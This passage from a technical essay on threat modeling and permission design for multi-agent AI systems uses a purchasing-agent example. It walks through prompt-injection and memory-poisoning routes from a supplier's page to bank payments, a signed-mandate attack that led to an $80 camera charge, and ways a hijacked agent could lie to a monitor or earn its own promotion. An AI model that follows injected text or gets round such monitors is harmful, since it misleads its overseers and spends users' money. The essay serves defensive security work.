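Vₜ contains messages, tool interactions, retrieved texts and results, each labeled with a timestamp and the agent that produced it. Eₜ contains links showing which items depended on which others. Monday's note about the fee and Tuesday's note about delivery times would be separate points in this graph, but the purchasing diagram shows both as arrow 11.

Agents add components in some products but not in others. ServiceNow's software brought in an agent that had access to protected tickets to help one that only sorted tickets. The purchasing system has the same three agents, two data stores and seventeen arrows all week, and only the text in the stores changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* argues that the model's behaviour defines an agent's trust boundaries at runtime. That claim is too broad for the purchasing system.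 The supplier's text changes what crosses the payments boundary, but the boundary stays where it is whatever a model does, because only the payments agent has the payment tool.

Fewer harmful paths depend on new components than one might expect from the third premise. The €900 deposit, the false bank account and the €450 fee all used arrows already in the diagram. All three needed new text to pass along those arrows, and the fee also needed a new entry in the schedule.

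The conclusion also depends on a reviewer being unable to foresee the additions. A reviewer who knows that an orchestrator may recruit any discoverable agent can draw those connections on the diagram in advance. Nobody at OpenAI had planned the message board, so it was much harder to foresee.

A static diagram can therefore miss a path by omitting the arrow, or by showing the arrow without its authority, instruction level or timing. The table applies this distinction to earlier cases, assuming a careful diagram of each system.

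| Case | Would the route be on the diagram? | What the diagram would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recruited in ServiceNow | Only if the reviewer drew every possible recruit | The arrow between the two agents |
| OpenAI's message board | No | The whole channel |
| Repository text passed to a coding subagent | Yes | The rise from tool level to user level |
| The supplier's €450 fee | Yes | Who authorised the payment, and the delay |
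| Start-up hooks in Claude Code | Only if the harness had its own box | That the command ran before the user agreed |

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports experiments that varied how messages travelled, which requests had authorisation, and which actions the tools carried out. It concludes that the communication layout alone is not enough to tell whether a group of agents is safe. When every action required a valid proof of authorisation, the check rejected invalid proofs, but a compromised signer could still supply a false claim that satisfied the policy. The tasks were synthetic, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in real systems.

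### From a web page to the bank

A reviewer can trace the supplier's influence on the purchasing diagram with a pencil. Four routes lead from a supplier's site to the bank without visiting any box twice:

| Arrows | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 9 | The research agent reports to the main agent, which assigns a payment | The €900 deposit |
| 5, 6, 13, 15, 9 | The main agent saves the findings, and the payments agent reads them | A false account number in a note on an order |
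| 5, 11, 15, 9 | The research agent saves a note, and the payments agent reads it | The false bank account |
| 5, 11, 14, 7, 9 | The main agent reads the note and assigns a payment | The €450 fee, if the main agent had acted at once |

At least for a small system whose diagram includes its memory, these four routes show that *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) goes too far in claiming that older frameworks can't follow threats through memory, planning and tools. The paper applies a newer method to a network-monitoring agent.

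Tracing the routes still leaves out much of what makes them dangerous. Arrow 9 doesn't show that the payments agent may spend up to €5,000, or whether the manager approved this payee. Arrows 14 and 16 show text entering the main agent's context, but not whether the harness presents that text as a tool result, a user message or part of the system prompt.

The diagram also doesn't show timing. On Wednesday the fee went from the main agent to the schedule (arrow 17), and on Friday it came back (arrow 16). A list of routes that never revisit a box leaves out this detour, which allowed a payment to start on a day when nobody had asked for one.

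The supplier's claim became a stored fact at arrow 11 and a job at arrow 17, and neither arrow crosses a boundary. All four routes do cross the internet, payments and bank boundaries elsewhere, so a reviewer following the usual advice to look hardest at boundaries would focus on arrows 5, 7, 9 and 15. The diagram also can't be used to tell the attack from ordinary business, because honest prices take the same routes.

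A signature on an arrow doesn't settle the question of authority either. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed "mandate" records what a user has authorised a shopping agent to buy. They built a test system and demonstrated attacks on it. One worked as follows:

1. A software update changed only the prompt of the subagent that compared each mandate with the user's request. The subagent now accepted differences that seemed justified.
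2. The user asked for one camera costing no more than $50.
3. The merchant's catalogue claimed that the purchase might need authorisation for up to $80. Its quote tool returned a range of $50 to $80 and named no payee.
4. The subagent raised no warning, and the user approved a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who could receive the money.
5. The merchant charged $80 for the camera.

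Every signature was valid. The update changed a sentence in a prompt but no components or connections, so diagrams made before and after it would have looked the same.

### Drawing every possible arrow

If the trouble is absent arrows, the team could draw them all. Among n agents that may all delegate to each other, there are n(n − 1) arrows, which is 20 for five agents and 90 for ten. A large sheet of paper could hold them, but the number of routes grows much faster. The number of loop-free chains from one given agent to another is:

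C(n) = Σ (n − 2)! / (n − 2 − k)!, summed over k = 0 to n − 2

Here k is the number of agents between the first and last in a chain. With five agents, there is one direct chain, three with one agent in between, six with two and six with all three, which makes 16. With ten agents, there are 109,601. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 228 eight-hour days. The count leaves out routes through shared memory and chains that return to an agent, as the fee did.

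A diagram with too many arrows can still rule out a route, because software can check whether any route exists without listing them all. If the diagram includes every connection the system could use and has no route from the research agent to the bank, no such route can form. The team should therefore leave out only the connections that the harness blocks. A ServiceNow customer who puts the sorting agent and the record agent in separate teams could remove the arrows between them if the software enforces the separation and the agents share no other channel.

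Such a drawing can also show where one control would cover many routes, such as at arrow 9 in the purchasing system, which is the last step in all four routes. But if every agent can reach every other agent and every tool, the drawing will always show a route, and it won't help the team decide which routes matter.

### Tampering with a data store

Defenders of STRIDE can rightly point out that its tampering category already covers changes to stored data. The *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) reproduces a standard table that lists tampering as a threat to data stores, and the STRIDE entries for the purchasing system included a changed account number in the shared memory. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists memory contamination under tampering.

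Classifying the attack as tampering doesn't lead to the right control, however. The usual control for tampering limits who may write to the memory. The research agent is allowed to write there, so the false account number would get through. To stop it, the team has to trace the number back to the supplier's page. As with Schneider's office assistant, checking each component separately is not enough.

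This weakness is older than AI agents. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a STRIDE review of test equipment for electricity grids. The review worked well for individual components but came with a warning that it could miss threats that arise only between them. The 2009 project had already found the standard table unsuitable, so it checked each data flow for tampering instead.

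Another version, STRIDE-per-interaction, examines the sender, the receiver and what passes between them. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains that this version exists because threats result from interactions, so a reviewer can't always judge them one component at a time. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises a controlled comparison in which teams using this version did better than teams that went through the components. The work concerned ordinary software. The method also covers only one arrow at a time, and even the shortest route from the supplier to the bank has four.

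*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to AI agents and uses AI models to read architecture diagrams. The new category can help a team remember to consider memory poisoning, but the team still has to work out how a note saved to memory on Monday could affect a payment on Friday.

### Forbidding additions at runtime

A design can also rule out new components. *Agentproof* (2026) checks the graph of an agent workflow before release, as a required step in the software build. Some frameworks let agents join a team or change its rules during a run, and for these the paper calls for a new check at runtime or a workflow definition that nobody can change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* proposes permission tokens built so that authority cannot grow at a hand-off.

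Enforcing the approved design at runtime works well against connections missing from the diagram. If the harness refuses every delegate that isn't in the design, the ServiceNow attack can't recruit a second agent. But this requires the enforcing software to control every channel, including shared services like the one that held OpenAI's message board.

The answer doesn't cover attacks that use approved connections. The purchasing system has a fixed set of agents and connections, and it still paid the €450. *Agentproof* leaves prompt injection and other problems in the content of model output to separate defences. To block the fee by changing the design, the company would have to stop agents from writing to the memory or the schedule, which would also stop useful work.

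### Layers and zones

MAESTRO is a method for finding threats to AI agents that divides a system into seven layers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, lists them from bottom to top:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, including databases and document search
3. Agent frameworks, the software for building agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
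6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications.

A team using MAESTRO sorts its system's components into these layers, looks for threats in each one, and then considers how a weakness in one layer could affect another. It ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans controls, and keeps monitoring after release. In the purchasing system, the shared memory belongs to the data operations layer and the harness to the agent frameworks layer. The team would therefore have to consider the harness, even though the diagram has no box for it.

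Huang argues that STRIDE handles autonomous behaviour poorly and doesn't explicitly consider how multiple agents affect each other. MAESTRO prompts the team to consider both. But its layers describe technology, so the notes, the schedule and the false account number could all fall in the same layer. A search for threats between layers would then miss a route that stays mostly within one. SAS's *Threat modeling for agentic systems* (2025) usefully suggests representing goals and instructions in the threat model, just as data flows and trust boundaries are. The model would then show the schedule as a source of goals as well as a data store.

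Schneider's method starts with the route an attack takes. It divides an agent system into five zones, and the team follows a realistic attack from one to the next. For the €450 fee, the result would be:

| Day | Step | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The research agent reads the supplier's page | Input surfaces |
| Monday | It saves a note about the fee | Memory and state |
| Wednesday | The main agent decides that the fee is a deadline | Planning and reasoning |
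| Wednesday | It adds the payment to the schedule | Memory and state |
| Friday | It assigns the payment | Inter-agent communication |
| Friday | The payments agent pays | Tool execution |

The team treats each move between zones as a trust boundary. This brings arrows 11 and 17 into the review, although neither crosses a boundary on the original diagram. The team can then turn the most dangerous routes into attack trees, which show the steps an attacker must combine and the alternatives at each step.

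A review that checks only for direct instructions can still miss a path. Schneider's checklist in *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?* includes the question of whether an agent with high exposure to outsiders can directly instruct one with high privileges. In the purchasing system it can't, because the research agent has no direct line to the payments agent. But the main agent still passes the research agent's claims to the payments agent.

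Schneider also checks each type of session for three properties that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The research agent has all three, since it reads the company's notes, visits suppliers' pages and sends page requests. The payments agent reads no web pages, so it has all three only if the reviewer counts the shared memory as untrusted.

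### Repeating the drawing

A team can also redo its threat model more often. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends making threat modeling part of the build pipeline, so that it runs again when the software changes. If the threat model included prompts, rerunning it could catch the change that led to the $80 camera, but it would not catch a task that an agent added to its own schedule between releases.

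Drawing each session separately would show timing, but could split the attack into parts that look harmless. Monday's drawing would contain arrows 5 and 11, which lead from a web page to a note. Wednesday's would contain arrows 1, 14 and 17, for the manager's request, the note and the new task. Friday's would contain arrows 16, 7, 15 and 9, which lead from the schedule to the bank. No single drawing would connect the supplier with the payment, so the team would have to join the drawings wherever one session reads something that an earlier one wrote.

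### Graphs built from logs

Software can make those connections from a record of what the agents did. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) starts with the provenance graphs that investigators already use, which record how programs, files and network addresses interacted over time. It adds agents, their roles, their messages and the tasks they delegated. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) extends an inventory of a system's parts with the system's changing state at runtime.

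*AgentTracer* (2026) works backwards from a suspicious event. It finds the part of the log that matches the event, leaves out failed tool calls and the reasoning attached to them, and follows the points where the agent departed from its intended task. If the logs covered all three sessions, this kind of search could trace Friday's payment back through the schedule and the note to the supplier's page, and supply the order and timing that the static diagram lacks.

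However, a log contains only routes that agents have already taken, while the static diagram showed all four routes to the bank before anyone had used them. *AgentTracer* also needs a suspicious event to start from, and a €450 payment to an approved supplier, well under the €5,000 limit, might never look suspicious. *BRA-Audit* acts earlier, inspecting selected points during a run so that the system can block or undo what follows, but this would help with the fee only if one of those points came before the bank received the order.

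### What the lists of threats contain

Lists of known threats help a team name what it finds. In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten risks for applications that use agents. The table gives the examples from the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario.

| Entry | Risk | Example in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
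| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An exploit of GitHub's tool server for agents |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | A flaw in AutoGPT, an early agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Spoofed messages between agents |
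| ASI08 | Cascading failures | False signals in automated pipelines |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | Confident explanations that lead people to approve harm |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An incident at Replit, a coding platform |

One attack can involve many entries on the list. Schneider describes a customer service system in which a hidden instruction in a support ticket leads to an unauthorised account change, and he assigns six of the ten entries to steps in that attack. A team that recorded a control for each risk could still overlook how the steps fit together.

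MITRE ATLAS is a larger catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It contains 84 techniques, according to *AI Agentic Threat Modeling*, a guide from the software vendor Augment Code. Like the OWASP list, ATLAS can show a team what to look for, but the team has to find out which techniques would work in its own system and in what order.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) compares 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A language model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, and the team checked and refined them through expert review. The team then scored each framework's treatment of each threat on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The frameworks scored lowest on unpredictable behaviour (1.231 on average) and data leakage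 (1.340). Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

The 65.3% is hard to interpret. It can't be a simple share of threats, because a framework that covered 65.3% of all the threats would have to cover a majority in at least one category, and the study reports that no framework did. It may be the share of available points. In that case, if the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the reported averages suggest, a framework that mentioned none of the threats would still score 33%. The study measured what the frameworks contain and did not test whether teams that use them find more flaws.

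### Which method finds more real flaws

Only Aviv and colleagues compared a newer method directly with STRIDE on an agent system. They first used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to Google's payment protocol. Then they ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to do a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. Another language model judged which of the 48 threats STRIDE-GPT had found.

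| Type of threat | Found fully | Found partly | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what the user's authorisation means | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Misusing or faking someone's authority | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Compromised software, registries or connections | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reusing or mixing up transaction data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **13** | **16** |

STRIDE-GPT found two-thirds of the threats at least in part, and it found no threats that were missing from the MAESTRO list. It found eight of the nine threats involving authority, but only six of the ten in which someone changed the meaning of an authorisation. The $80 camera attack relied on two threats of this second type.

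The comparison favoured MAESTRO in several ways. The MAESTRO list, which researchers had worked on in detail, was the answer key, whereas STRIDE-GPT had one automated attempt per deployment. The team checked by hand the matches that the judging model reported, but not the cases where it reported no match. Two outside specialists confirmed that the 16 remaining threats were valid and distinct, but this does not show that STRIDE-GPT missed them. These were possible threats to a protocol, and the team demonstrated the most serious ones on its own test system because no complete public deployment existed.

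The best evidence about real flaws comes from work that began with a static diagram. Zhang and colleagues drew the data flows of the OpenClaw assistant, applied STRIDE at three trust boundaries, and identified five kinds of weakness in its code. They then studied 229 published security flaws in OpenClaw and wrote rules for two source code scanners. After finishing the rules, they collected another 217 flaws and tested the rules on them.

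| Scanner | Flaws found with its standard rules | Flaws found with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The study counted a flaw as found if the scanner raised any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix it, which is a generous test. On the current version of OpenClaw, only 6 of the 50 warnings the team checked by hand were correct. The past flaws also guided the rules, so the results can't be credited to the diagram alone. The study deliberately left out failures that arise only at runtime or depend on the model's judgement, which include most of the attacks on the purchasing system. Its results show that a static diagram can help find many real flaws in an agent's code, but they don't show how this approach compares with MAESTRO or five-zone tracing.

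No published comparison shows that any of these methods finds more real flaws than another in working agent systems. Huang presents MAESTRO without testing it against other methods, and Schneider bases his approach on his own security reviews. A fair test would give similar teams the same running system and the same number of hours, have each team use a different method, and count the attacks each team could then carry out. It would also have to run for several sessions, as the MemoryDojo benchmark does.

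## Permissions that keep up with a changing agent

After a team has looked for attack paths, the purchasing system still needs a way to decide whether the payments agent may send the €450 on Friday. The agent relies on a permission to spend up to €5,000, which the company granted when it installed the payment tool. Since then, the shared memory has filled with notes from suppliers' pages and the main agent has added tasks to the schedule, but the limit has not changed.

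### When an old permission stops fitting

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask when a grant, meaning one act of authorisation by a user and its limits, remains valid after the agent or its situation has changed. They call this the problem of authorisation continuity. They treat the model and its harness together as the party the user authorised, so a new memory, tool or subagent can matter as much as a new model.

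They sort the changes that a security check should watch for into six types. The examples here come mostly from the purchasing system.

| What changes | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The harness switches to another model, or the agent rewrites an instruction | Something different now chooses the actions |
| Capability | A tool's maker changes how the tool works | The same call may have new effects |
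| Delegation | The main agent starts a new subagent | The user never assessed the agent that now uses the authority |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting an order to placing it | The next action is harder to undo |
| Trust context | A supplier's claim becomes a stored note | An outsider may now influence later actions |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off a log or an approval step | The grant has lost a safeguard that made it acceptable |

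Common permission policies handle these changes badly. Granting full access for a whole session accounts for none of the six. Asking the user before every action catches more of them but interrupts the user constantly. A company could tie the grant to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state, but then saving a supplier's phone number would cancel it. If the grant were tied to the list of tools instead, it would stay valid even after the agent gained a new memory or entered a new phase of the task.

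### A ceiling and a list of changes

Zhang and Zhang propose a grant that fixes three things at the start:

- **The effect ceiling, B:** every effect that the agent could ever be allowed to cause under this grant.
- **The initial active authority, P₀:** the part of B that the agent may use straight away.
- **The transition envelope:** a list of the types of change that the grant may survive.

A monitor outside the agent enforces all three. As the work goes on, the system proposes a new set of permitted effects, and the monitor removes anything above the ceiling:

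Pₜ = Pₜ(proposed) ∩ B

Pₜ is the active authority at time t. The system can shrink it freely but can expand it only with evidence the grant specifies, such as a passed test. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

The envelope works separately from the ceiling. If a change outside the list occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. For example, if the harness switches to another company's model, the agent's possible effects may be the same, but the user might not have trusted the new model with them.

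The ceiling also limits how much authority an agent can gain through good behaviour. An agent that runs its own tests may be able to influence their results, so a hijacked agent could produce the evidence for more authority. Zhang and Zhang accept such evidence for deciding how much of B to activate, because at worst the agent gets all of B. A firm limit below B needs evidence the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation.

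They object to schemes that eventually remove an agent's last limit if it has a good record. If the agent can produce all the evidence for its own promotion, the system can guarantee only the limits that apply at the highest stage the agent can reach, whatever stage it is in today. Evidence also accumulates during a session, so the agent's active permissions tend to rise to the maximum and stay there unless the system drops those the agent has stopped using.

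### A coding agent that moves from testing to deployment

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test and then put the new version on a staging server, which is a private copy of a website for trials. The grant contains these sets:

B = {edit source, run tests, deploy to staging}

P₀ = {edit source, run tests}

The envelope allows a move to the deployment phase, and the grant requires the developer's approval before the agent gains any new effect.

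1. The agent edits the source and runs the tests, both of which P₀ permits.
2. The tests pass, and the agent moves on to deployment. Its model, harness, memory and tools are exactly as they were, but it can no longer finish the task without changing a remote server.
3. A file in the repository recommends deploying to the public site as well, so the system proposes {deploy to staging, deploy to production}.
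4. The monitor finds the phase change in the envelope and asks the developer, who approves.
5. The monitor compares the proposal with B and leaves only {deploy to staging}.
6. The agent updates the staging server. If it tries to update the public site, the monitor refuses.

A check of the tool list would have missed the second step, because the same command tool can run tests and deploy software. If the developer had left the phase change out of the envelope, the monitor would have suspended the grant at the fourth step, even though deploying to staging is below the ceiling.

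The monitor also needs a reliable way to determine which phase the agent is in. A hijacked agent could claim that it was still testing. In this example, the lie wouldn't help it, because P₀ doesn't include deployment. The lie would matter if the developer had activated every permission in the ceiling at the start to avoid later approval requests.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to an agent can extend its protected effects beyond the ceilings its user issued. A protected effect is one that the monitor is meant to control. The proof has four assumptions:

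- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- An action never does more than the monitor believes it is requesting.
- All active authority, including a delegate's, stays within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent can't change the monitor.

Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor believes action a is requesting, and Eff(Sₜ, a) the effects it actually has when the system is in state Sₜ. The monitor allows an action only if Pₜ contains everything in Req(a). Therefore:

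Eff(Sₜ, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The action does no more than it requests, it requests no more than the active authority allows, and the active authority never exceeds the ceiling. This holds for every protected effect because each one passes through the monitor. A delegate's authority lies within that of the agent above it, so every delegate in a finite chain stays within a ceiling that the user issued.

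A longer version of the proof requires each action to fit within a single grant. Suppose one grant lets the payments agent pay Supplier A up to €5,000, and another lets it pay Supplier B up to €400. If the monitor could combine the grants, it might allow a €3,000 payment to Supplier B by taking the payee from the second grant and the limit from the first.

The theorem does not guarantee that a permitted action serves the user. The €450 fee is well below the payments agent's €5,000 limit, so the company could lose the money without any violation of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks through a combination of permitted actions. An agent with one grant to read a confidential price list and another to send messages could reveal a price in a message.

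### Credentials for a chain of delegates

The ceiling must also apply to each delegate. A delegation credential is a signed token that records what its holder may do and where that authority came from. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues can record this chain of delegation, but it doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe a broker that sits between agents and their tools and keeps that link. In the purchasing system, it could work as follows:

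1. The manager logs in and approves an order. The broker signs a first token, which allows one payment of up to €400 to Supplier B before noon.
2. The main agent asks the broker for a token that the payments agent can use. The broker checks that the first token belongs to the main agent.
3. The broker signs a second token. This one may have a lower amount, fewer tools or an earlier expiry time than the first, but it can't add anything. It also names the payments agent as its holder.
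4. The payments agent presents its token with each tool call. The broker checks the signature, the holder's identity and the limits, and whether anyone has revoked this token or an earlier one in the chain.
5. The broker records the whole chain in a log designed to reveal tampering.

The broker signs every token in this design. With macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, a holder can add restrictions without going back to the issuer, but can't remove any.

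Revoking one token also disables every token derived from it. If the manager withdraws permission at 9:20, the payments agent's next call fails, even if its own token was due to last until noon.

The €900 deposit would fail at the fourth step because it exceeds €400. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker describes an action only by its tool and resource, so the company would have to add the check on amounts. The €450 fee would fail too, as long as the company issued tokens only for orders the manager had approved. If it also issued them for anything in the daily schedule, the broker would supply a valid token for the false fee.

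### What existing frameworks and standards lack

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and they consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions after a prompt injection, and a compromised subagent with too much authority. They derive eight requirements from these threats and compare them with nine standards and token types. The last column shows how many of the nine they judge able to meet each requirement in full.

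| Requirement | Meaning | Standards that can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every agent's authority leads back to a person's grant | 3 of 9 |
| Attenuation | A hand-off can only narrow authority | 2 of 9 |
| Tokens tied to their holder | A thief can't use a stolen token elsewhere | 3 of 9 |
| Short life | A token soon expires | 5 of 9 |
| Key rotation | The system replaces its keys automatically | 1 of 9 |
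| Revocation | A withdrawal quickly reaches every checkpoint | 0 of 9 |
| Complete audit | A tamper-evident log links each important action to its chain | 0 of 9 |
| Enforcement outside the model | Software other than the model makes the decision | 3 of 9 |

No standard fully meets more than three of the eight requirements. Many of the features each one lacks exist in another, but there is no agreed way to combine them for agents that delegate to each other.

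Three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the requirements by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add these protections themselves. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, did better because they require short-lived tokens that work only with a named server, but they don't narrow authority at each hand-off.

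These findings depend on the pair's own reading of code and specifications, and their two tables disagree about MCP on three of the eight requirements. The pair also work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. They cite a separate audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph's lack of built-in protection. They also cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

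Their broker blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The 8,100 figure reflects the size of the simulated system. The tests did not include a live language model or check whether the broker would wrongly block ordinary tasks. One attack succeeded, as expected, when the attacker could pose as the token's rightful holder.

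### Work on common standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has several proposals for agent identity. One of these, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), recommends combining existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. Each agent would have one stable identifier and short-lived credentials that the language model never sees. When a user withdraws access, other services would receive a signal and stop accepting the old permission.

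The draft comes from engineers at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, but the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. It also leaves open how to turn a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses auditing, because current logs often record separate events without showing who delegated what.

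Progress on formal standards is uneven. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants at a session in July 2026 supported forming a working group on communication between agents, but not its proposed scope. A more general draft on credentials for software was closer to completion, with only detailed comments still to resolve, according to IETF notes from that month. Another group is working on how automated programs identify themselves to websites, but its charter, the IETF's *WG Action*, excludes communication between agents and the identity of the person behind an agent.

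The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has since replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The page includes a summary of the comments and still describes the project as a potential one. A company that installs agents now therefore can't wait for a finished standard. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

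### Permissions tied to a purpose

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that controls where delegates may send data. Each permission names its holder and purpose, the types of data it covers, the operations allowed and the permitted destinations, and it limits further delegation. A delegate can pass on a narrower permission but can't add anything to it, and cancelling a permission cancels all those derived from it.

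Suppose a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent asks a second agent to format it. The second agent receives permission to process confidential clauses and return the result to the user. If it follows an instruction hidden in the contract and tries to send the clauses to an outside address, the monitor, which makes the final decision, blocks the attempt because that address isn't a permitted destination.

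The main test used five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. Each attack used a tool result, shared memory or another agent's message to deliver hostile text meant to make the agent send data outside, create a delegate with extra authority, or use a cancelled permission. This gave 45 attacks (5 × 3 × 3), and the team paired each with a harmless version of the task.

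DelegateGuard stopped all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. The team describes this test as a check that the software follows its own rules, since every attack broke one of them. Two small open models were also given the hostile text. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals.

A harder test compared DelegateGuard with three other protections on complete tasks run by scripted agents. It added attacks that stayed within the permissions the agents already had.

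| Protection | Attacked tasks that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of approved destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels on data | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any secret in outgoing text | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On these measures, DelegateGuard did no better than a plain list of destinations. It did better in ten other cases, stopping all of them while the list and the simple version of data labels allowed them. In five, an agent continued after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it sent the wrong type of data to an approved destination. The team chose these cases because they break rules that a list of destinations can't express.

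When Qwen2.5-7B ran the tasks over several turns, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9, and the model completed all 45 harmless tasks. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read and so could reveal details of a secret security flaw.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any monitor whose rule ignores the content and amount of the data. Such a monitor has to give the same answer to a harmless comment and a comment containing a secret. On three more tasks with publicly visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. The researchers recommend adding a separate content check for such destinations, though the filter they tested blocked 80% of harmless tasks.

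DelegateGuard also depends on the first permission being right, which the tests took from a template. When the team added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When the purpose was too broad, the monitor instead blocked all 45 harmless actions.

### Harmful actions below the ceiling

All of these schemes depend on someone choosing the right limits at the start. In the purchasing system, a standing limit of €5,000 allows both the deposit and the fee, whereas permissions for individual approved orders would block them. DelegateGuard would need an extra rule for such permissions because its check ignores amounts.

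Such precise permissions suit buying paper because the manager can describe each payment in advance. But a developer who asks an agent to find the cause of a fault doesn't know which files or services the agent will need. A low ceiling would interrupt the agent repeatedly, and a high one would allow many harmful actions. The schemes can keep an agent within a ceiling, but Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing it, and Kasselman and colleagues leave that step outside their draft.

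### Requests that users approve without reading

If a system asks for approval whenever something changes, its users may start approving requests without checking them. Suppose the monitor suspends the purchasing company's grant each time the research agent stores outside text, including every supplier's price it saves. By the end of the week, the manager might be renewing the grant out of habit, and might do the same on the day the false fee arrives.

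A ceiling reduces the number of approval requests, because the system can allow ordinary actions below it without asking. But nobody looks at those actions, so the company has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate. As with confirming memory entries, it could limit requests to the riskiest cases, such as new payees and payments without an approved order.

Kasselman and colleagues address a different weakness in approval, which is that an agent can fake the user's answer. They say a separate authorisation server has to confirm any click in the agent's own window, for example through a notification on the user's phone. This makes faking harder, but the user may still approve without reading the question. The draft also notes that the existing protocol for such notifications is not well suited to requests in the middle of a task.

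None of the experiments on the broker or DelegateGuard included human approvers, so the results don't measure how many harmful requests approvers would catch or how quickly approvers would stop paying attention.

### Effects that the monitor can't see

The non-amplification theorem fails if the monitor has the wrong picture of the agent. Zhang and Zhang give an example in which the user allows a coding agent to edit files and run tests, but not to use the network:

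1. The harness loads a new network tool without telling the monitor.
2. The agent runs the tests, which the monitor still regards as a local action.
3. The new configuration sends the test results to an outside server.

The monitor applies its rules correctly, but to an outdated description of the system. The agent can repeat the action any number of times. Recording changes to the tool list would help in this case, but a remote tool can also change its behaviour without changing its name or description.

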